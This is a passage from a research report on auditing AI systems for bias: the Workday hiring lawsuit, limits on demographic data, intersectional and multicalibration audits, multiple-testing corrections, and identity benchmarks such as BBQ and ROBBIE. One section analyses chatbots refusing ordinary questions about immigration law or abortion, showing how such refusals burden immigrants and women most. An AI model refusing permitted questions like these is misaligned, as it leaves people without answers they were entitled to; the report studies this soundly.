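The age claim in the case has advanced furthest. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join it. To win, they must identify a specific practice and prove that it caused a significant disparity. Lin reasoned that even if the applicants' qualifications differ, they all raise the same question of whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, but she did not decide it.

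An audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't cover the disability claim either. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the argument that Workday's software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also reports Workday's reply that its technology considers only qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions. An auditor could test the claim with pairs of résumés that differ only in a two-year gap, but the city's law doesn't require it.

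The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14, 2026 to certify the case as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. It has not ruled on whether the software discriminates. Workday has also argued, HR Dive reports, that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way.

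Workday argues that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If that is right, after three years of litigation, the plaintiffs still lack the records they would need for a simple comparison by age.

### Why organisations lack the data

European law discourages some comparisons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data. These are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Exceptions include cases where the person gives explicit consent.

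Sex and age aren't special categories under the GDPR. A company still needs a lawful reason to hold data on them, but one is usually easier to find. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes the GDPR as heavily restricting data on ethnicity, sex and age alike. That description obscures a difference that could help explain why European researchers find gender easier to study than religion.

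Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the data, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them.

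These conditions suit a company testing its own product better than an outside auditor, who is one of the "other parties". Article 10 as passed in 2024 also left out most ordinary chatbots, which aren't high-risk, and companies that only use a system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to both. Even a broad permission only helps a company that has the data or can persuade people to supply it.

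American rules vary by sector. Lenders generally may not ask applicants for ordinary loans about their race or religion, but they must collect race, ethnicity and sex from mortgage applicants. Researchers can therefore look for racial gaps in mortgage lending but not religious ones, because the mortgage law doesn't include religion, as Simson and colleagues point out. They also note that the Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what employers may ask about disability.

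Practitioners describe further obstacles inside companies. In a 2021 study, Andrus, Spitzer, Brown and Xiang interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Andrus and Villeneuve draw on those interviews in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* to explain why companies seldom collect demographic data. Legal teams usually advise against it unless a law requires it. Customers may be suspicious of the questions. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may also have created evidence against itself.

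A company that won't ask people about themselves can pay workers to label them from photographs or text, or use a model to guess. Guessing is cheap and common, but it works only for some attributes. A first name is a fair clue to gender, and a surname and address together give some indication of race. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* describes disability, sexuality and religion as "frequently missing and often unmeasurable". Guessing can also cause a scandal, as it did when people learned that Facebook had been inferring users' "ethnic affinity". New York City doesn't accept guessed demographics in Local Law 144 audits, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

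The health-care company Anterior's test of its own product is an example of auditors relying on whatever data an organisation has already recorded. Anterior makes software that helps American health insurers decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They compared error rates between groups of patients instead of approval rates, because the groups may have different medical needs. They took patients' characteristics from the clinical documents.

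| Attribute | Usable cases | Share of all cases | Error rates | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6,786 | 94.7% | 5.8% for ages 22–50, 6.3% for 51 and over | about 100% |
| Sex | 6,505 | 90.8% | 5.8% for women, 6.3% for men | about 100% |
| Income, guessed from type of insurance | 1,929 | 26.9% | 5.9% for low, 5.7% for high | 88% |
| Race | 920 | 12.8% | 6.7% for non-White, 7.3% for White | 51% |

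Medical documents almost always give a patient's sex and date of birth, but they usually don't mention race. The team had to merge all non-White patients into one group. Error rates for this group and for White patients were similar in the 920 cases, but the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of five points, the smallest gap that Anterior had decided would matter. When the team adjusted for differences in the insurers' guidelines, the range of plausible gaps extended beyond five points, so they called the result on race inconclusive. The figure for income is low partly because the team left out patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, since being on Medicare reveals little about a patient's income.

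Outside auditors have even less to work with. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, to test how accurately an auditor could estimate gaps between groups from different kinds of data. Removing details from individual records or anonymising them to protect privacy could make the estimates much less reliable. The problem is probably worst for small groups, since earlier work cited in the paper found that estimates are especially unreliable when one group is much smaller than the other. Synthetic data can also drop unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities.

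Statisticians can sometimes work around missing attributes. Ramineni and colleagues describe a bank that knows its customers' occupations and savings but not their ethnicity. A public census gives the ethnic make-up of each occupation. The bank can combine the two to work out every pattern of ethnicity and savings that fits both, then calculate the approval gap under each.

The range of possible gaps in approval rates between ethnic groups may be very wide. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of clerks with high savings and 40% of clerks with low savings, and there are equal numbers of each. The census shows that half of all clerks belong to an ethnic minority. From these figures, the bank can't tell whether the minority clerks' approval rate is 40 points lower than that of other clerks (if they are all the low savers), 40 points higher (if they are all the high savers), or somewhere in between.

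In 25,000 simulated cases, the range that Ramineni and colleagues calculated always contained the true gap. Averaging over all the possible patterns gave estimates with almost no error on average, but individual estimates scattered around the true gap by about 15 percentage points. Estimates that imprecise could reveal severe discrimination but would miss a gap like the 2.12 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. The method also needs a census that records the attribute, and many censuses omit religion.

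### Attributes that researchers can change in a sentence

Audits of language models avoid most of these problems because the researcher invents the people. But signaling an attribute without changing anything else is difficult.

English pronouns make it easy to change only the gender in a sentence. Replacing "she" with "he" in "The doctor said she was late" changes the doctor's gender and nothing else, and researchers can generate thousands of such pairs automatically. They can also use pronouns to label existing text by gender. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues collected almost 400,000 online biographies and used "he" and "she" to determine each person's gender. They could not have identified who was Catholic or had diabetes this way, because no equally common word indicates either.

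Researchers who study gender and jobs can also check whether a model exaggerates the real imbalance, because government statistics report how many nurses or engineers are women. There is no comparable table for how many engineers have epilepsy. Ghosh and Wilson note that research on gender and jobs often relies on US occupational data.

Names can similarly signal race, though less cleanly, since a name can also suggest social class or age. Age is harder to isolate. A researcher who moves a candidate's graduation date back 25 years has to either fill the extra years with jobs, which makes the candidate more experienced, or leave a suspicious gap.

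Signalling disability on a résumé usually requires extra text. When Glazko and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-4 ranks résumés, they added items such as a disability leadership award, which made one résumé stronger than the other. GPT-4 still tended to rank the stronger résumé lower, which made the result more striking. But if they had found no difference, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the extra award could have offset a bias against disability.

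Researchers have a mathematical reason to prefer attributes with two values. Ramineni and colleagues limited their experiments to three variables with two values each, because computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers can easily fit "male" and "female" into such a design, but to include religion they would have to merge or discard most of the world's religions.

### The same three datasets

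Ramineni and colleagues' study also illustrates the influence of habit. They introduce their method with ethnic discrimination in bank lending but tested it on other problems. Their real data came from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which an earlier survey had found to be the datasets fairness researchers use most. Adult contains American census records from 1994, which researchers use to predict income. German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers. The team compared people by sex in Adult and German Credit, and by race, Black or White, in COMPAS.

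Researchers have good reasons for these choices. Readers know the datasets, reviewers expect them, and using the same data makes it easier to compare a new method with old ones. But the datasets then determine which groups researchers learn about. Simson and colleagues describe this as self-reinforcing, because each paper that follows the custom gives later researchers more reason to follow it. They cite Birhane and colleagues' review of FAccT and AIES papers, in which race and gender came up about ten times as often as religion, disability, socio-economic status or sexual orientation.

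Researchers can keep using a dataset out of habit after it has been shown to be faulty. The statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the widely used version of German Credit comes with the wrong key to its codes. The 310 customers whom researchers treat as women are a mixture of single men and of women who are or have been married. The 690 "men" include 92 single women. Nobody can fully separate men from women in these data, yet Ramineni and colleagues still describe the customers as 69% male and 31% female.

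Researchers may also take their idea of bias from earlier work. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers they studied (82%) never gave a working definition of "bias" beyond a mathematical or technical one. They cite Blodgett and colleagues' argument that researchers who share an understanding of bias tend to follow each other. If a paper doesn't explain why it measures gender bias, readers can't examine the reasoning and may simply copy the measurement.

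Simson and colleagues give more specific explanations for some omissions. They suggest that researchers avoid studying disability because it covers so many conditions, raises difficult questions about data ethics and could get them accused of oversimplifying. They think wealth gets less attention partly because many people believe the rich and the poor have earned their positions. A researcher who shares that belief won't see a gap between rich and poor borrowers as unfair. These interpretations are plausible, but Simson and colleagues reached them by reading papers and datasets, not by asking the researchers.

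### How well each explanation fits

Legal protection alone can't explain which attributes researchers study. Every legal list that Simson and colleagues surveyed protects both race and religion, yet none of the experiments they reviewed used religion.

Reporting requirements explain more of the focus on identity categories than bans on discrimination do. Many laws forbid religious discrimination, yet American employers and mortgage lenders must report people's race and sex but not their religion. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that organisations generally start collecting demographic data only after a law or company standard has defined discrimination narrowly enough to enforce. The law thus affects research indirectly, by determining which columns exist in the data.

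Reporting duties still don't explain why gender leads. The EEOC's form treats sex and race alike, but Ghosh and Wilson found more than two and a half times as many papers on gender as on race, in a sample with a lot of language research. In Simson and colleagues' experiments with tables of data, race was far more common. Researchers may be studying the categories that are easiest to find in their materials, which are gender in language research, because of pronouns, and race in tabular datasets such as COMPAS. The two samples also differ in their dates and conferences, so the comparison only suggests this explanation. Age fits it too. It isn't on the EEOC's form, but dates of birth are widely recorded, and age comes third in Ghosh and Wilson's count.

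The GDPR explains less of the focus on identity categories than practitioners' complaints suggest. Most fairness datasets are American, and the three most popular all predate May 2018, when the regulation took effect. Race is also one of the most studied attributes, even though the GDPR restricts data on it. Simson and colleagues likewise conclude that data protection is only part of the explanation. Data protection rules probably matter more for companies that test their own products than for academics who download public data.

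Privacy law and missing data can't explain the neglect of social issues, because researchers don't need anyone's personal data to study what a chatbot writes about gun policy. They can change the topic of a request as easily as a pronoun, and Röttger and colleagues did so for 212 issues. Discrimination law may matter more, because it doesn't give anyone a claim when a chatbot writes a one-sided essay about immigration. Habit probably matters too, as does the lack of agreement on what a fair answer is.

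### Whether official demand is changing

If legal demand influences what auditors test, recent American policy should eventually change which issues audits cover. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact was later deleted.

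The federal government had not been very active before the order. The EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), though it had filed a brief in support of Mobley. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Some states are also adding pressure on employers. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers therefore still have reasons to compare protected groups, even if federal agencies no longer press them to.

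On July 23, 2025, Trump signed a second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model should be nonpartisan and that its developers should not deliberately build in ideological judgments. To check neutrality, an auditor has to examine the model's answers, which is closer to an audit of issue bias. AI companies have begun to publish their own neutrality tests.

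However, the order's examples are mostly about identity. It cites image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. It names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as the main ideology to keep out of models and defines it largely in terms of race and sex. A vendor who tested only for the problems in the order would examine how a model writes about race and gender, and could skip gun policy, drug policy and taxation.

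The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't prescribe a list of issues to test or a minimum score, so a vendor can comply without auditing a wide range of subjects.

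## Theory: what a fixed list of categories can and cannot detect

Suppose a company runs a screening tool on 1,000 job applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and the tool approves 250 of each. The applicants include 100 disabled people, 50 of each sex. The tool approves only 10 of them, five men and five women, but 490 of the other 900.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
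| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Women | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Disabled | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Not disabled | 900 | 490 | 54.4% |

An auditor who compares men with women gets an impact ratio of 1, the best possible result, but comparing the same applicants by disability gives 0.10 / 0.544, or about 0.18, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The comparison by sex does not detect the disparity by disability because disabled people are equally common among the men and the women, so their rejections lower both selection rates equally. Even if all 100 disabled applicants were women, and the selection rates by disability stayed the same, the tool would approve about 46% of women and 54% of men. The impact ratio by sex would be 0.84, which still passes the four-fifths rule.

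### Gaps that appear only in combinations

Adding disability to the list would reveal that gap. Others can stay hidden even when every relevant attribute is on the list, because they affect only people with a certain combination of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model approves all Black men and all White women and rejects everyone else. With 250 applicants in each subgroup, the results look like this:

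| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both races | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The totals show perfect parity by race and by sex, although the model rejects every Black woman and every White man. Such patterns can arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which models adjusted with common fairness methods often passed a fairness test on single attributes but still had substantial gaps between intersectional subgroups.

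An audit under New York's Local Law 144 would reveal this pattern because it combines sex and race, but it would miss the disabled applicants in the first table.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 subgroups and 30 divide them into more than a billion. Kearns and colleagues therefore define auditing as a search in which the auditor must either name a group that the model treats too differently from the whole population or declare the model fair. The auditor sees each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, but not the other information the model used.

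In their definition, how different is too different depends on the size of the group. For selection rates, a model passes if every group satisfies this condition:

**group's share of the population × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ**

The auditor chooses the limit γ (gamma). In the table above, Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the result is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. For the disabled applicants in the first table, the result is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. An auditor who set γ at 0.05 would object to the treatment of Black women but accept a tool that rejects 90% of disabled applicants.

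Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because selection rates estimated from a few people are unreliable. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects that this lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people whom fairness rules are meant to protect. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since its share of the population multiplied by the disparity can't reach 0.01 even if the model rejects every member. The weighting also gives companies a reason not to collect more data on a neglected group, because increasing the group's share of the dataset can turn a pass into a fail.

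The search is also hard for computers. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a simple rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance. The two are related because if a model treats a group differently, knowing whether someone belongs to the group helps to predict the model's decision. In the gerrymandered example, someone who knows only an applicant's race or only the applicant's sex can do no better than guess, but someone who knows both can predict every decision. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the first one's decisions from people's protected attributes and see which attributes it relies on.

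Under standard assumptions in computer science, no program can quickly find a badly treated group in every case where one exists, even for groups with descriptions as simple as "Black, female and over 40". Ordinary learning methods still often work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. But a badly treated group may exist even when these methods find none.

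Searching every possible group would be pointless, because any model that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group of people it was wrong about. The auditor has to limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe in advance.

### What multicalibration adds

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents a related approach, developed independently, for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if its predictions match how often things happen. For example, of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% repay.

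Calibration for a whole group can hide unfairness within it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people in a poor neighbourhood a 20% chance of repaying a loan, and 20 of them do repay, so the predictions are calibrated for the neighbourhood. But 20 of the 100 have held the same job for years, and 16 of those repay, compared with four of the other 80. The model treats these 20 mostly reliable borrowers as bad risks because it gives everyone in the neighbourhood the same estimate.

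Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, for example every group that a short series of yes-or-no questions about the data can pick out. If the data include job history, the model would have to give the long-term employees a chance of about 80%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can adjust an existing model to meet this requirement with almost no loss of accuracy. In the worst case, finding the groups is as hard as the search that Kearns and colleagues describe.

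The groups don't have to be defined by protected attributes, which is an advantage over a fixed list of identity categories. Nobody has to think of a group such as "long-term employees in poor neighbourhoods" beforehand. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a version that Meta runs in hundreds of its models. They argue that earlier versions saw little use in industry partly because engineers had to define each group by hand, such as "adults in the US". With MCGrad, engineers list only the features, such as age and country, and the program finds the combinations for which the predictions are off.

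Someone still has to list the features, and the data have to contain them. If the screening company in the first example never recorded disability, the search that Kearns and colleagues describe couldn't find the gap. Multicalibration might find part of it through other information, such as two years out of work, but no one would learn that illness was the reason. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may mean little if the attributes are too limited to distinguish the qualified members of a group. The guarantees also don't address unfair data. A hiring model trained on ratings from managers who disliked disabled employees can be perfectly multicalibrated and still predict the same unfair ratings.

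*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that practical experiments commonly use a fixed collection of groups defined by the dataset's attributes. Its own mortgage data has groups defined by ethnicity, sex and race.

Some researchers look for groups that nobody has listed. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration may overlook groups not chosen in advance, and proposes looking for clusters of people in the model's representations. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, review methods meant to improve results for the worst-off unknown group, for example by using the model's errors to help infer who belongs to it. These methods may help people whom no dataset identifies, but an auditor would still have to identify them before telling them, or a court, that the model had treated them badly.

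None of these methods helps auditors find social issues to test, because they all look for groups among the people in a dataset. An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot writes about gun policy has to think of that topic and ask the chatbot about it.

### The price of a longer list

A longer list of categories can reveal more gaps, but testing them all also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance, on each test, of reporting a gap where none exists. With k independent tests of a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 14% for three tests and 93% for 52. A single significant gap among 52 comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model is unfair.

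The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect, so the auditor needs more data. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which the required sample is proportional to (a + b)². The value of a depends on the threshold, and b depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. For one test at the 5% level with 80% power, (a + b)² is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. For 421 tests it is (3.85 + 0.84)², or about 22, so the audit needs 2.8 times as much data.

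| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm without correction | Bonferroni threshold for each test | Sample needed for each test, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 52 | 93% | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| 421 | almost 100% | 0.012% | 2.8 |

The sample needed for each test grows much more slowly than the list of categories. Small groups are a bigger problem. By the formula, detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 45% in two groups of equal size takes about 3,100 applicants for a single test and about 8,800 for each of 421 tests. If the less favoured group makes up only 2% of applicants, even a single test needs about 39,700.

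One set of applicants' records can be used to test every attribute it contains, whereas an auditor of a chatbot usually has to write new requests for each group or issue. For the chatbot, 421 corrected tests would therefore take nearly 1,200 times as many requests as one ordinary test. But requests cost little, and the auditor can invent as many disabled applicants as the test needs. Covering many groups and issues is therefore more practical in audits of language models than in audits that rely on records of real people.

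When an audit relies on records, subgroups quickly become too small to test. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a European auditor might need 2,592 subgroups to cover every combination of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, without including age. A company with 10,000 records would have fewer than four people in the average subgroup. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group can be too small to provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap. If a tool approves half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a subgroup by chance about 6% of the time, so that result isn't significant at the 5% level.

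Whether a model counts as fair to a group with little data depends on whether fairness or unfairness has to be proven. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an optimist, who considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who considers it unfair until the data show that it works well enough for everyone. Suppose a model is right about 20 of the 25 people in a group, or 80%. The plausible range for its true accuracy is roughly 67% to 93%. If the required accuracy is 75%, which falls inside that range, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. The optimist's rule is convenient for companies, because a model is harder to fault when there is little data about a group.

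Auditors can also control false alarms less strictly than Bonferroni does. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish certifying that a model works adequately for a group from flagging groups that may have a problem. They argue that a false certificate is worse than a false flag, so for flags it is enough to limit the expected share that are wrong. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also adopts. The auditor ranks the results by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were fair) and compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 2 × 5%/m and so on. The auditor then flags every group up to the last one that passes. Suppose four groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all four, so the auditor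 flags only the first group. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three.

Cherian and Candès applied this method to ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. They grouped 6,781 defendants by race, sex, age and combinations of the three, and looked for groups in which the tool wrongly labelled people high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the problem was concentrated in the young. The best-known audit in the field had compared defendants by race, and adding sex and age to the list showed that age mattered too.

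A long list is also easier to justify when the auditor treats it as a first look. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for certifying violations, where a false accusation is harmful, and for early screening, where missing a problem may be worse. An auditor could screen many groups with a sensitive test and then collect new data to test the few that look suspicious, since reusing the screening data would exaggerate the evidence.

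### Whether identity deserves priority

When data and money are limited, auditors have to prioritise some groups, and there is a serious moral case for starting with the ones that discrimination law protects. Part of that case rests on social salience. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. Race and sex qualify, but eye colour doesn't. A tool that rejected green-eyed applicants would wrong them, but the next employer, landlord or bank would probably treat them like anyone else. A Black applicant may face similar obstacles with all of them, so the losses add up.

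Past discrimination strengthens the case for auditing identity categories. Where law or custom kept a group out of good jobs or neighbourhoods, the records developers use to train a model probably reflect that exclusion, so an auditor has reason to expect a gap before testing. If the model then disadvantages the same group, it also continues an old injustice, which makes the harm worse than an isolated error of the same size.

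Protected groups also have enforceable rights. An applicant who learns that a tool rejects older people can sue, and a regulator can demand changes. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) describes compliance with anti-discrimination law as one of the biggest motives for fairness work in practice.

Wang also argues that the worry about thousands of subgroups is serious only in the abstract, because in a real case auditors can consult the law and the history of discrimination to decide which groups matter. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality, she considered only Black and White men and women, and those four groups were enough to make her point.

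These moral reasons justify giving identity categories priority, but they don't justify concentrating on gender and race, as most researchers do. Religion and disability are also socially salient, have histories of persecution or exclusion, and have legal protection in many countries, yet none of the experiments that Simson and colleagues reviewed tested for either. Wang adds that a Western focus on race and gender can lead researchers to neglect caste, which Indian law covers.

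Enforceability is the weakest of the three reasons, because rights change. Legislators might not protect a group until someone has documented how others treat it, and auditors who test only for violations of existing rights won't produce that evidence.

Adding more groups to a list is not enough either. Wang criticises a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that took the stereotype "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and applied it to other groups, including Asians, even though people tend to hold the opposite stereotype about them. Another benchmark contains over 450,000 test sentences, which its designers made by combining about 600 groups with 26 templates and various descriptive words. These tests cover many groups but don't examine the harms particular to each, such as the misgendering of transgender people.

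She proposes choosing the categories for each use instead. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, she would examine gender, race, age and learning ability, and might leave out sexual orientation and marital status. She expects learning ability to matter most, and an auditor who started from the usual categories could easily omit it.

The case for priority is less useful for choosing between social issues. It justifies comparing racial groups in a hiring audit before comparing people by eye colour, but it doesn't justify testing a hiring tool before testing what a chatbot tells voters about a tax proposal. A misleading answer could affect millions of people of every race and sex, though each of them probably loses less than someone who is unfairly refused a job. Comparing the two requires weighing small, widespread harms against large, concentrated ones, and people can reasonably disagree about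 how to do that.

### The baseline problem

A gap of zero is the default standard for group audits. Tang and colleagues prefer instead to set a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and count only larger gaps as violations. The right tolerance depends on the legal and ethical context.

Parity isn't always right, even for groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a company that predicts people's risk of genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equal predictions for both would be wrong. They also cite proofs that, except in unusual cases, a model can't both be calibrated for two groups and have equal error rates across them. This conflict was at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected that false alarm rates differed by race, and the tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally informative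 for both races. Both sides accepted that some measure should be equal but disagreed about which one.

For an essay on gun policy, it isn't clear what should equal what. If an auditor requires balance, somebody has to decide which questions are open enough to need it, and that decision is political. If the auditor requires agreement with public opinion, they have to choose a public, since Americans and Japanese people differ on guns, and the fair answer would change whenever opinion did. The auditor can use evidence to check some parts of the debate, such as whether waiting periods reduce suicides, but not to decide how much liberty a given reduction is worth.

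The closest equivalent of parity is to make the same request for both sides of an issue. An auditor could ask a chatbot for 100 essays in favour of stricter gun laws and 100 against, and compare how many it refuses to write. If it refused 30 of one and 10 of the other, the demographic parity difference, calculated with the usual formula, would be 20 percentage points. This test suits issues with two sides that most people consider legitimate. It can't identify those issues, and equal refusals don't guarantee essays of equal quality.

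An auditor can also measure a stance, report it, and let readers judge it. Such a report is harder to turn into a pass or a fail, which probably makes it less attractive to regulators and to companies that want a certificate.

Another possibility is to require a minimum level of performance instead of equal performance. Himmelreich and colleagues propose this for groups, arguing that a model should perform well enough for everyone. For issues, the rule might require a chatbot to describe the main positions accurately and answer factual questions about what the law allows. People who disagree about guns could accept such a rule more easily than they could agree on the right stance.

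### When refusing a subject burdens one group

How a model handles an issue can also affect groups unequally, even when it treats every user alike. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of questions about immigration law, regardless of who asks. In a city with 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 people born in the country, 200 immigrants and 20 native-born residents each ask one such question. The chatbot would refuse about 80 immigrants and 8 native-born residents.

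| | Immigrants | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who ask about immigration law | 200 | 20 |
| People refused an answer | 80 | 8 |
| Refusal rate among those who ask | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all residents refused | 8% | 0.8% |

If a model refuses a question no matter who asks it, an auditor who sends that question in the names of immigrants and of people born in the country will find no gap. But immigrants are ten times as likely to need an answer, so they are ten times as likely to go without one. This resembles disparate impact, although refusing to answer a question may not break any discrimination law. Similarly, a refusal to discuss abortion would matter most to women who are considering one.

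This gives an auditor a reason to object to some refusals without deciding what the right immigration policy is. It also helps auditors choose issues, since one who cares mainly about protected groups could start with the subjects those groups most need to ask about. But the auditor would need to know which groups ask about which subjects, and companies seldom publish that. An unequal burden also isn't always a fault. For example, a chatbot's refusal to write insults about immigrants mainly burdens people who want to insult them.

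## Experiments with longer lists of identities

The simplest way to widen an audit is to keep the same test and add more identity groups. Several teams have done this with language models since 2022, and their results show what an audit limited to gender and race would have missed.

### From six groups to hundreds

BBQ, a 2022 benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must answer which of them was the secretary. The choices are the man, the woman and some version of "not enough information". Each question comes in two forms. The ambiguous form gives no clue, so only the third answer is correct. The other form supplies the missing fact, and the model has to use it even if it contradicts a stereotype. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts 11 categories in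 BBQ. Nine are single attributes, including disability, religion and physical appearance, and two combine race with another attribute.

HolisticBias, also from 2022, covers far more groups. It is the collection Wang criticises, and its more than 450,000 test sentences are built around phrases such as "disabled parent" and "blue-collar grandfather". A later version has more than 700 descriptive terms.

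*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used these phrases to compare a short list of identities with a long one. The short list came from Regard, an older test with 60 sentence openings such as "The woman worked as". It covers six groups: men, women, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. For the long list, the researchers put the HolisticBias phrases into the same kind of opening ("The Catholic grandmother worked as"), which produced 214,460 prompts. Language models completed the sentences, and a second program judged whether each completion showed a low opinion of the person.

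For each list, the team compared every group's rate of negative completions with the model's overall rate. The scores below are the percentage of groups whose rate might be higher than the overall rate, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Score with six groups | Score with the HolisticBias groups |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 50.0% | 84.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 33.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.7% | 66.8% |
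| BLOOM 3B | 83.3% | 63.3% |

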